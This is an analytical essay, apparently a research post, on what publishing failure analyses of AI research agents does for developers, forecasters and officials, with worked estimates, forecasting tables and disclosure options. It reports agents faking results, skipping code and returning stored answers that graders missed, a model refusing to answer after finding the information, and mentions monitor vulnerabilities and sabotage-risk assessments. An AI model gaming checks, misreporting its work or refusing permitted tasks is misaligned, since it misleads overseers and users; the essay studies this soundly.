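| Smaller developer | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2% | 60 days | 1.2 days |
| Academic team | 12 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2% | 135 days | 2.7 days |
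| Leading laboratory, important fault it had missed | 12 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 10% | 135 days | 13.5 days |

Publishing an ordinary fault helps smaller developers and academic teams more than it helps a leading laboratory, but their gains don't directly advance the most capable systems. For the leading laboratory, learning of an important fault it had missed is worth over 100 times as much as learning of an ordinary one. If only one published fault in 50 were of that kind, it would still be worth more than twice as much to the laboratory as the other 49 together. So even if almost every report changes little, the average effect can be larger than those reports suggest.

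Nobody has measured any of the four inputs. A laboratory, or an evaluator with inside access, could learn something about m by searching the laboratory's records for the first mention of a fault and comparing the date with that of the outside report. They would find out when the laboratory knew about the fault, but would still have to guess when it would have repaired it. A new model may also remove the fault before anyone repairs it, which would make m shorter.

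The trials with Scale AI's engineers don't give a value for f because they measured the agent's score, not the time until a fault was repaired. A survey of engineers could give a rough value for p if respondents remember what they read.

g is probably the hardest to measure. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate become the new bottlenecks. A repair that saves an agent half its time on experiments might speed up the laboratory's research by much less than 2%, if the researchers were already waiting for computers.

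## What failure reports add to measurement and forecasting

Forecasters and officials read failure analyses to learn how far to trust a benchmark score and how soon agents might overcome the problems that stop them now.

### Faults in the tests

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. A language model then searched the logs from four of the benchmarks for specific behaviours, such as breaking an instruction or hitting a technical barrier. Some of the agents' apparent successes and failures turned out to be caused by faults in the tests.

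The worst case was TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark whose official agent had real test examples in its prompt. The researchers had spent about $1,000 on runs before they found the leak in the logs, and nobody could have spotted it from the final scores. They discarded every result from that agent.

Another benchmark, AssistantBench, tests whether agents can find information on the web. Its instructions said to return a blank answer if they couldn't find it, but the scaffold's instructions said to write an answer and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models wrote an explanation of why they were abstaining, and the benchmark graded the explanation as an answer. The benchmark's instructions also said not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, followed this so strictly that they declined to answer even after finding the right information.

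Other faults can make agents look better than they are. On CORE-Bench, some agents reported results without running the code that was supposed to produce them. One agent could not run a simulation comparing two scheduling programs, so it named the program that usually consumes more energy. If that guess were right, the agent would get credit for work it hadn't done.

The researchers also counted how often agents hit a barrier in their surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package:

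| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% |

Removing the barriers would not necessarily turn about 40% of failures into successes. The AssistantBench contrast arises partly because the researchers counted a barrier there only when the agent never gave a final answer. On SciCode, more than a quarter of successful runs also had a barrier. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether correcting a fault would have led to success or just exposed the next error. To find out, they would have to save each run at the moment of failure, correct the error and let the agent continue, which they could not afford.

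People checked some of the model's labels by hand. For three behaviours, they agreed with 87%, 94% and 100% of the flags they examined. They looked only at runs the model had flagged, so they don't know how many runs with these behaviours it missed.

Logs also show differences between failures that get the same score. An agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks the user's credit card number. In one of the discarded airline runs, the customer had a budget of $1,000 and the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle bookings would want to know about that error, whatever the agent's average score.

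### Predictions made before the runs

Before their runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators how likely the original researchers were to rate an agent's paper a weak accept or better. The median answer was 30%, and individual answers ranged from 10% or less to 95%. The reviewers rejected both papers.

Two rejections are weak evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate. If each paper had an independent 30% chance of acceptance, reviewers would reject both 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. They would reject both 81% of the time if each paper had a 10% chance, and 25% of the time if each had a 50% chance. Two rejections are therefore about three times as likely if 10% was right than if 50% was, which should not settle which estimate was better.

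Nine of 11 respondents expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve, but the logs showed that this didn't happen.

Six respondents expected the agents to make up results, and they were partly right. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent had instructions to check their work and caught all five cases.

Respondents predicted the main reason for failure more accurately. Seven of the 12 said that a failed paper would most likely fall short on creativity and judgment, and only one named execution. Someone who saw only the two rejections could still have believed that agents get stuck on broken software.

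The survey is small, and two of the respondents helped review one of the papers, so the predictions and the verdicts weren't fully independent. The respondents also gave a median chance of 60% to a more modest goal, a defensible new answer that was not yet a publishable paper. That forecast is hard to score because the agents produced some minor findings that interested the reviewers, but no substantive answer to either question.

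### Forecasts built from missing abilities

Forecasters can use a list of AI systems' weaknesses to estimate when a capability will arrive. The best-known example is the forecast behind AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over the coding work of AI research in 2027. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a developer would have a "superhuman coder", which they defined as a system that can do any coding task the developer's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The developer must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer using 5% of its computing budget.

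Their "benchmarks-and-gaps" method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scores. The forecasters estimate when agents will reach roughly the level of the best human experts on it. Then they list what such an agent would still be unable to do in a real company, and estimate how many months of progress each gap represents at the pace of 2024. They asked professional forecasters at a company called FutureSearch to do the same. These are the median estimates, in months:

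| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

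The first row draws on time-horizon data from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The last row is a simple sum, which tends to understate the median total because each estimate allows for a small chance of a very long delay.

A simplified version of the calculation is

T = S + G / k − d

S is the date when agents reach expert level on the benchmark, and G is the sum of the gaps. k is the average pace of progress compared with 2024, which should exceed 1 as AI speeds up research. d is how far developers' internal models are ahead of public ones. The actual method simulates thousands of possible futures and lets the pace change over time.

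Suppose S is July 2026, G is Lifland's 42.5 months, k is an invented pace of 1.5 and d is 1.2 months. The gaps would then take 42.5 / 1.5 = 28.3 months to close. Subtracting 1.2 leaves about 27 months, so the superhuman coder would arrive in October 2028.

Suppose a failure analysis shows that agents do much worse when nothing scores their work automatically. The forecaster raises that gap from 6 months to 18, which makes the forecast date 12 / 1.5 = 8 months later, in June 2029. A new RE-Bench score could not have led to this revision, because RE-Bench always gives agents a score to aim at.

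The forecasters did use such observations. Jurkovic compared how agents performed on METR's "messier" tasks, which more closely resemble ordinary work, and on cleaner ones. For tasks longer than an hour, the best success rate on messy tasks matched what agents had achieved on clean tasks seven months earlier. FutureSearch noted that agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about three times. Agents that depend so heavily on a score may struggle on tasks that don't provide one.

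The definition of the milestone determines which failures matter. A superhuman coder has to implement experiments but not choose them. Kirgis and colleagues mostly saw failures of research judgment, which don't directly delay this milestone. But those failures are evidence against another of Lifland and Jurkovic's guesses, that the first superhuman coder would also have at least as much research taste as the median researcher at a leading company.

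Even a good list of weaknesses leaves the date very uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for the feedback gap runs from 0.8 to 45 months. A failure analysis can show that the gap exists, but it doesn't measure how long developers will need to close it. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports that FutureSearch used the same method and got a median of January 2032, about three years later than Lifland's original result. After allowing for factors outside the model, FutureSearch changed its median to November 2033. Other assumptions can matter as much as the gaps. When Lifland revised the model in May 2025, his median became 15 months later, moving from December 2028 to March 2030, without any change to the gap estimates listed in the update. The largest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

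*Comments on AI 2027* makes a more basic objection, that people are bad at judging which abilities a job requires, so they discover more each time AI closes the known gaps. The reply was that with earlier benchmarks it was generally clearer that solving them would leave AI far from superhuman coding, but that the history is still a warning, since some people once thought a machine that mastered chess would have to be generally intelligent. The row for unforeseen gaps is an attempt to allow for this, although nobody can know whether 5.5 months is enough. The leaderboard's logs present a similar problem, since correcting one error might only have exposed another.

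AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a common, informal way of forecasting general AI, in which people consider whether current systems lack something important, such as original thinking or the ability to keep learning, and then rely on their own judgment. Failure analyses give these forecasters some evidence about what agents lack.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that by mid-2026 AI had progressed at about 70 to 90% of the speed the AI 2027 scenario predicted.

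### Weaknesses and safety thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks tie precautions to capability thresholds, such as the ability to automate AI research. A developer can argue that a model is below this threshold by pointing to what it still does badly. The argument works only if a better scaffold would not fix those weaknesses.

In its guidance for evaluators, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a limit on what the model can do, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. METR judged 68 (45%) of 152 failed GPT-4o runs to be real failures and 78 (51%) to be spurious. The remaining six looked fixable with task-specific changes.

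These proportions make a low score much less reassuring. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks. If 51% of its 60 failures are spurious, simple repairs might let it solve up to 31 more, for a total of 71. The actual total would probably be lower, since some runs contain several faults. But a developer that had promised extra precautions at a score of 60 could not safely conclude that the model was below that threshold.

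METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. Small changes to the scaffold had improved results substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. In such a case, the failure analysis weakens the claim that a model is safe, even though it lists what the model got wrong.

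Thresholds for research automation also require evidence of what models have already done. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in July, it advertised that the model had helped post-train a smaller one (train it further after its initial training), saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, does not mention this. Someone who judged the model's research ability from the card alone would have missed a relevant success.

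Officials need other information as well. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) criticize benchmarks for mostly covering software engineering and leaving out how agents generate ideas and choose between them. There is even less data on the effects of automation. For example, nobody outside the companies knows whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams, or how often its errors get past human reviewers.

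Kirgis and colleagues provide a little of this. Their work covers the choice of ideas and offers limited evidence about review, because their main agents caught five results that other agents had invented. But that experiment doesn't show how many errors a developer's own staff miss, which only the developer can find out.

According to Kirgis and colleagues, a July report from the Elasticity Institute on the economics of self-improving AI distinguishes a speed-up in narrow abilities from one across the whole range of research. It also calls for more data on how AI's strengths and weaknesses compare with those of human researchers. A failure analysis usually provides only the AI side of that comparison, since few studies examine the logs of people attempting the same projects.

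### How long a reported failure stays true

A weakness may disappear before a forecaster or an official acts on the report. METR's sorting of GPT-4o's failures gives a rough indication of which weaknesses will last, because it in effect predicts that the spurious failures would be easy to remove and the real ones harder. A proper test would rerun the 152 failed attempts with later models and record which kinds of failure disappeared first.

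Spurious failures persisted after METR's study of GPT-4o. Its later work on the o1 models still left many failures that looked fixable. Each new model can have its own easily fixed failures, and an evaluator with brief access may not have time to fix them.

Many limits that were "real" in METR's sense have probably gone too. Nobody knew how to fix these limits in 2024, but a new model could still remove them. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete tasks of about 15 minutes 80% of the time. METR's tentative figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours, but at a 50% success rate. Lifland and Jurkovic report that requiring 80% success makes METR's figures about five times shorter, which would put GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly two hours. The increase is far larger than any difference METR found between scaffolds in its February comparison, so most of it probably came from better models.

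Reports on how well agents reproduce research have also become outdated quickly. The CORE-Bench logs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* date from 2025. By the following summer, some of the same researchers had written about what to do with CORE-Bench after saturation, when scores are too high to distinguish strong models.

Other weaknesses have lasted longer. Kirgis and colleagues link their agents' poor response to criticism to a familiar fault of language models, which often fail to question the premise of a request. As of July, models had not saturated SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, although they had saturated tests that were far more technical. Researchers at Epoch AI had frontier models play a complicated board game with a notepad for recording lessons, and the models were no better after 30 attempts.

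The short-lived faults tend to occur in tasks with checkable results, which developers can use as a reward in training. Faults of judgment may last longer because there is less to check. Only a few examples support this pattern, but it suggests that a forecaster should assume a report of failed debugging is out of date after a year and be slower to discard a report of poor judgment.

Quick repairs can also improve forecasts if someone records them. Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data for task length, cost and speed, but estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. If evaluators repeated the same failure analysis with each new model, they would learn roughly when each fault disappeared. Forecasters could then replace some of their guesses about how long such gaps take to close.

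### False reassurance

Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons why automated AI research may not be far away even if agents cannot produce a publishable paper. AI development may not depend on open-ended research of the kind they tested, since a company could make rapid progress by improving measurable results such as training speed. Or it may depend on open-ended research, but not on the particular skills their agents lacked. In either case, an accurate list of the agents' weaknesses would be little help in forecasting how fast AI will improve.

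Evaluators may also find the weaknesses they expect. Some of the study's core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. They acknowledge that this view could have influenced the experiments and their reading of the logs. They released the reviews, survey answers and available logs so that others could check their work, and invited people who disagree to collaborate.

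The same study also shows how a failure analysis can correct complacency. Nine of 11 respondents had underestimated the agents' engineering, and the logs showed this clearly. If the researchers had listed only the agents' faults, readers would have learned nothing about the engineering. A report is less likely to mislead if its writers also describe what the agents did well and name the model and scaffold they tested.

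### Who uses the measurements

In July 2026, someone who had written one of METR's test tasks questioned whether measuring AI's general capabilities reduces risk at all. Safety researchers, including the writer, use METR's time-horizon graph to plan their work, but some of its most influential readers are investors. The venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it is the performance of agents on long tasks. The writer suspected that the graph had attracted more money to AI, while members of the public who might be interested in it already knew roughly what AI could do.

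One reader replied that the graph could not have influenced models released before it appeared in March 2025, and that progress depends on computing power and data regardless of what people believe about a graph. The first point is correct but leaves out every later model. The second doesn't answer the worry about investment, because investment pays for the computing power. The reader also noted that the graph had helped the forecasters behind AI 2027, which is useful, though someone still has to act on the forecast.

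The writer's own best counterargument was that governments seem to learn from such measurements and may represent their citizens better than companies do. There is little direct evidence that any government decision has depended on a failure analysis of a research agent. The clearest documented uses are by evaluators, who discarded the contaminated airline results and declined to put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities. Christiano's guess that better understanding could greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover assumes that developers and governments also act on that understanding.

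The writer preferred evaluations that imply how AI should change, such as tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. A failure analysis implies more about what to change than a score does, but some of the fixes it encourages would make agents more capable without making them safer.

Measurements are more likely to affect decisions if someone decides in advance what they are for. Chan and colleagues assign each of their main recommendations to companies, governments or outside researchers, and suggest that companies report sensitive figures to governments in confidence. They also recommend reading the figures together. For example, a company might find that it relies on AI for more high-stakes decisions while its staff find more defects in AI-generated research. Either trend alone might have an innocent explanation, but both at once would be a reason to check whether human review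 was keeping up.

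## How much of an analysis to publish

An evaluator can publish a failure analysis but withhold the parts that would help developers most, such as the full logs or the code for a fix. This works only when the public and developers need different parts. For example, a forecaster can learn a lot from a count of failures without the details an engineer would need to prevent them.

### What evaluators have released

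ARC Evals was cautious at first, describing its tests of GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023 without releasing transcripts, details of the agents or a detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought outsiders learn the most from such material and wanted ARC Evals to eventually share considerably more.

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) reported how four agents did on 12 tasks related to gaining resources and making copies of themselves. They listed the agents' common weaknesses, gave a short reason for each failure, printed prompts and linked to full transcripts, but said they were not publishing the agents' code "at this time".

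Some of the remaining secrecy probably achieved little. The results table calls the agents Agent 1 to Agent 4 instead of naming the models, but a reader can match two of them to the worked examples in the same paper. One example hides the exact commands an agent sent to its scaffold, while an appendix prints other agents' commands in full. Kinniment and colleagues built the agents from publicly known techniques, so the code can't have contained much that was new to a developer.

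METR (formerly ARC Evals) keeps many of its tasks private, largely to protect the benchmark. The METR employee who defended the time-horizon work also considered publishing numbers less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark. None of these options appealed to the employee in the current environment, though they might later.

Kirgis and colleagues released the experts' reviews, the survey answers, the agents' code and the logs. For the project on tabular data, they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper because the human researchers' own paper was not yet public. Fei and colleagues released the tasks and all 800 trajectories with their labels.

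METR's Frontier Risk Report needed stricter rules because it involved companies' secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence about whether agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public report but had no editorial control, according to METR's announcement as reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR, says the report is over 300 pages long. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists this exercise, which ran from February to March 2026, and another from August to October.

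METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to combine assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry. Combining results is another way to remove detail. An evaluator that assessed four companies could report that agents at some of them share a fault without revealing which.

### One finding at four levels

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied dropped promising hypotheses after underpowered tests, which have too little data to reliably detect a real effect. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. If an agent tries the old and new methods on 50 examples each, it will find a statistically significant improvement only about 8% of the time. An agent that takes "not significant" to mean "wrong" would reject the new method the other 92% of the time.

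The number of examples needed for each method is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Here n is about 1,250, or 25 times as many examples as the agent used.

An evaluator could publish this finding at any of four levels. The numbers in the table come from an invented study of 40 research projects.

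| Level | What the evaluator publishes |
|---|---|
| Count | In 26 of 40 runs, the agent rejected a hypothesis that human researchers had confirmed. |
| Symptom | The agent tests each idea once, on about 50 examples, and never returns to it if the result is not significant. |
| Cause, with logs | The agent never works out how many examples a test needs, and it treats the lack of a significant effect as proof that the idea is wrong. The logs are attached. |
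| Tested remedy | A program calculates the sample size and stops the agent from rejecting an idea until the test is large enough. In 40 new runs, the number with a wrong rejection falls from 26 to 9. The code is attached. |

A forecaster gets much of what they need from the count, especially if evaluators repeat it with each new model. A critic gets little, because they can't check how the evaluator decided which hypotheses were correct. A developer learns that the agent has a problem but not where it begins. The nearest real counts have the same limits, and would not lead an engineer to look at sample sizes. Fei and colleagues found that 52.5% of their runs included an experiment that did not test the hypothesis it was supposed to test, and 77.5% included a conclusion that the method did not support.

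Describing the symptom helps a forecaster judge which work the fault affects. An agent trying to speed up training can easily measure each change many times, so small samples should matter less there than in open-ended research. A critic can look for the same behaviour in other agents. But the developer gains the most from this level of detail, because anyone who has taken a statistics course will read "about 50 examples" and think of using more. An evaluator who describes this symptom but withholds the cause and the remedy has therefore still told the developer most of what it needs to fix the fault.

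Critics gain the most from the cause and the logs, because these let them test other explanations. A bug in OpenClaw, the scaffold that Kirgis and colleagues used, crashed their agents' sessions 14 times in the project on tabular data and five times in the project on personality. After each crash, the scaffold started a new session with a short summary of the error, and the agent lost some of its context. The agents may have abandoned some ideas because they lost track of them. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the bug mattered much, since both runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of crashes. Many of the same failures also appeared when they repeated the tabular project in a scaffold without the bug. A critic could check what each agent did just after a restart, but the logs of the original tabular run, which had the most restarts, remain unpublished.

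Critics may need the agent's files as well as its transcript. In one run that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent had to search for the arrangement of a quantum error-correcting code that produced the fewest errors. Its program contained a real search, but returned a stored answer unless someone turned on a setting that the grader never used. A critic would have to trace which part of the code ran to notice this. Fei and colleagues also compared two automated judges. One read only the transcript and found 63.5% of the failures that human experts had labelled, while the other could open all the files and found 80.7%. The second judge also had more detailed instructions, so the files may not account for the whole difference.

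Knowing the cause of a failure helps a forecaster estimate whether the repair needs new software or a newly trained model, and helps a developer avoid repairing the wrong thing. The developer can also give the logs to an automated improver like the one Lee and colleagues built.

A tested remedy also shows a forecaster how hard the fault is to fix. If a short program prevents most of the errors, the weakness probably won't last long. The two repairs that Kirgis and colleagues tried achieved little, which suggests that the weaknesses they targeted may last longer. A developer gets a working repair, and a critic gets the best evidence about the cause, because the evaluator changed one thing and could see whether the failures stopped.

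The forecaster doesn't need the code, though. An evaluator could report that a simple software change reduced the wrong rejections from 26 runs to 9, without describing the change. Critics would then have to take the result on trust, and developers would still learn that a simple fix exists, which might be enough to make them look for it.

### Omitting, delaying and restricting

Of the ways to limit what an analysis discloses, leaving out remedies deprives the public of the least information, but it works only when the description of a failure doesn't make the fix obvious. It would conceal little if an agent's samples are too small, since the obvious fix is to use larger ones, but it would conceal more if the agent never considers a second hypothesis.

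Omitting every remedy would also hold back some that make agents easier to trust. Fei and colleagues argue that agents will keep taking invalid shortcuts until something outside their control checks whether their methods support their conclusions. Withholding that advice would mostly leave readers with less reliable papers. Evaluators could instead decide case by case. They could publish remedies that mainly make an agent's reports more accurate, and be slower to publish those that mainly help it work for longer.

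Delaying the logs lets forecasters have the counts immediately while developers wait for the details. Suppose a developer would repair a fault in m months without the logs, and having them would shorten whatever time remains by a fraction f. If the evaluator releases the logs after d months, the repair comes forward by

f × (m − d) months

or by nothing if d is greater than m. The table uses two of the invented cases from the earlier estimate of time saved, and assumes that the developer uses the logs:

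| Fault at a leading laboratory | m | f | Logs released at once | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.5 | 1 month | 0 | 0 |
| Important, and missed by staff | 12 | 0.75 | 9 months | 6.75 months | 0 |

A three-month delay removes all of the gain from the ordinary fault but only a quarter of the gain from the important one. Rare important faults accounted for most of the effect in the earlier estimate. A one-year delay would remove both gains, but critics would then be checking claims about a model that few people still used. A delay also has no effect if the developer can fix the fault from the written analysis alone.

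Under restricted access, selected critics read the full analysis and tell the public whether it is sound. METR reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report in this way, on the risk of sabotage by the company's own models, and publicly agreed with the assessment. The public has to trust the critics, but that is better than having no check.

Keeping restricted access secure also takes work. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's *Updates* still reports two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's infrastructure systematically. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A small academic team would probably have more trouble than METR in guarding hundreds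 of trajectories.

Who gets access to an analysis also matters. Kolt and colleagues would share information about risks with other participating developers, but sharing a failure analysis this way would give a guide to improving agents to the people most able to use it. Developers can also influence what the public sees by controlling access to their models. Of the 15 evaluation reports that METR lists, 12 involved a partnership with the developer, and the other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen. An evaluator who tests a public model without the developer's help can decide alone who sees the logs.

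### Why telling the developer first fits badly

Software security has its own compromise between openness and silence. A researcher who finds a hole in a program tells the vendor privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Publishing earlier would put the program's users at risk, because an attacker could use the hole against them. The repair protects those users, and almost everyone wants it to happen quickly.

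If a research agent tests ideas on only 50 examples, the main risk of publishing that fault is that the developer will fix it and speed up AI research. Knowing about the fault doesn't by itself let anyone attack the agent's users. A private report gives the developer everything it needs to fix the fault, while forecasters, officials and critics get nothing until later. If the developer is a leading laboratory, a private report also gives the information first to the company whose progress does most to advance the frontier.

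A publication deadline makes this worse. It would push the developer to make its agent more capable before the embarrassing report came out, whereas in software it pushes a slow vendor to protect its users. By then, the report might describe a fault that no longer existed. Forecasters would benefit if the developer disclosed when it fixed the fault, but an evaluator could also estimate that date by publishing immediately and testing each new model.

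Telling the developer first makes sense for some findings. In one run, Kirgis and colleagues found the agent had saved an access token, which works like a password, in its code repository. Anyone who releases files containing a token should cancel it first. METR also reports that researchers found new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal agents. An intruder or a misbehaving agent could exploit these, so the companies need time to fix them. The same reasoning supports the private reports METR wrote for the Frontier Risk Report, because those reports concerned agents that might cause harm inside the companies.

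### When other teams publish

A team that withholds a finding has little effect if another team publishes it. Suppose n other teams could make the same discovery, and each has a probability q of publishing it within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If five other teams each have an independent 30% chance of publishing the finding within a year, the chance that at least one does is 83%. One team's restraint would therefore keep the finding unpublished for the year only 17% of the time. If the other five teams agreed to be more careful and halved their chances to 15%, the chance that at least one published would still be 56%.

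Many other teams study how agents fail. Fei and colleagues cite a dozen earlier works on the subject, some of them about agents that don't do research. Releasing full records doesn't require a large organisation. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests coding agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. Its only author had no specific grant for the work and released the complete results, run records, code and prompts.

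Withholding a finding can achieve more when few others could discover it. If only one other team could, and it has a 30% chance of publishing within a year, withholding the finding gives a 70% chance that it stays unpublished for that year. This might apply to an important fault that developers have missed, or to a repair that took months to develop. Publishing such a finding could also speed up capability work the most.

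If only the evaluator has found a fault, the public won't hear about it from anyone else. The evaluator could publish how many times the fault occurred, describe the symptom without revealing how to fix it, and let a few independent critics examine the logs. If several teams have already described the fault, withholding the logs would mostly make the work harder to check.
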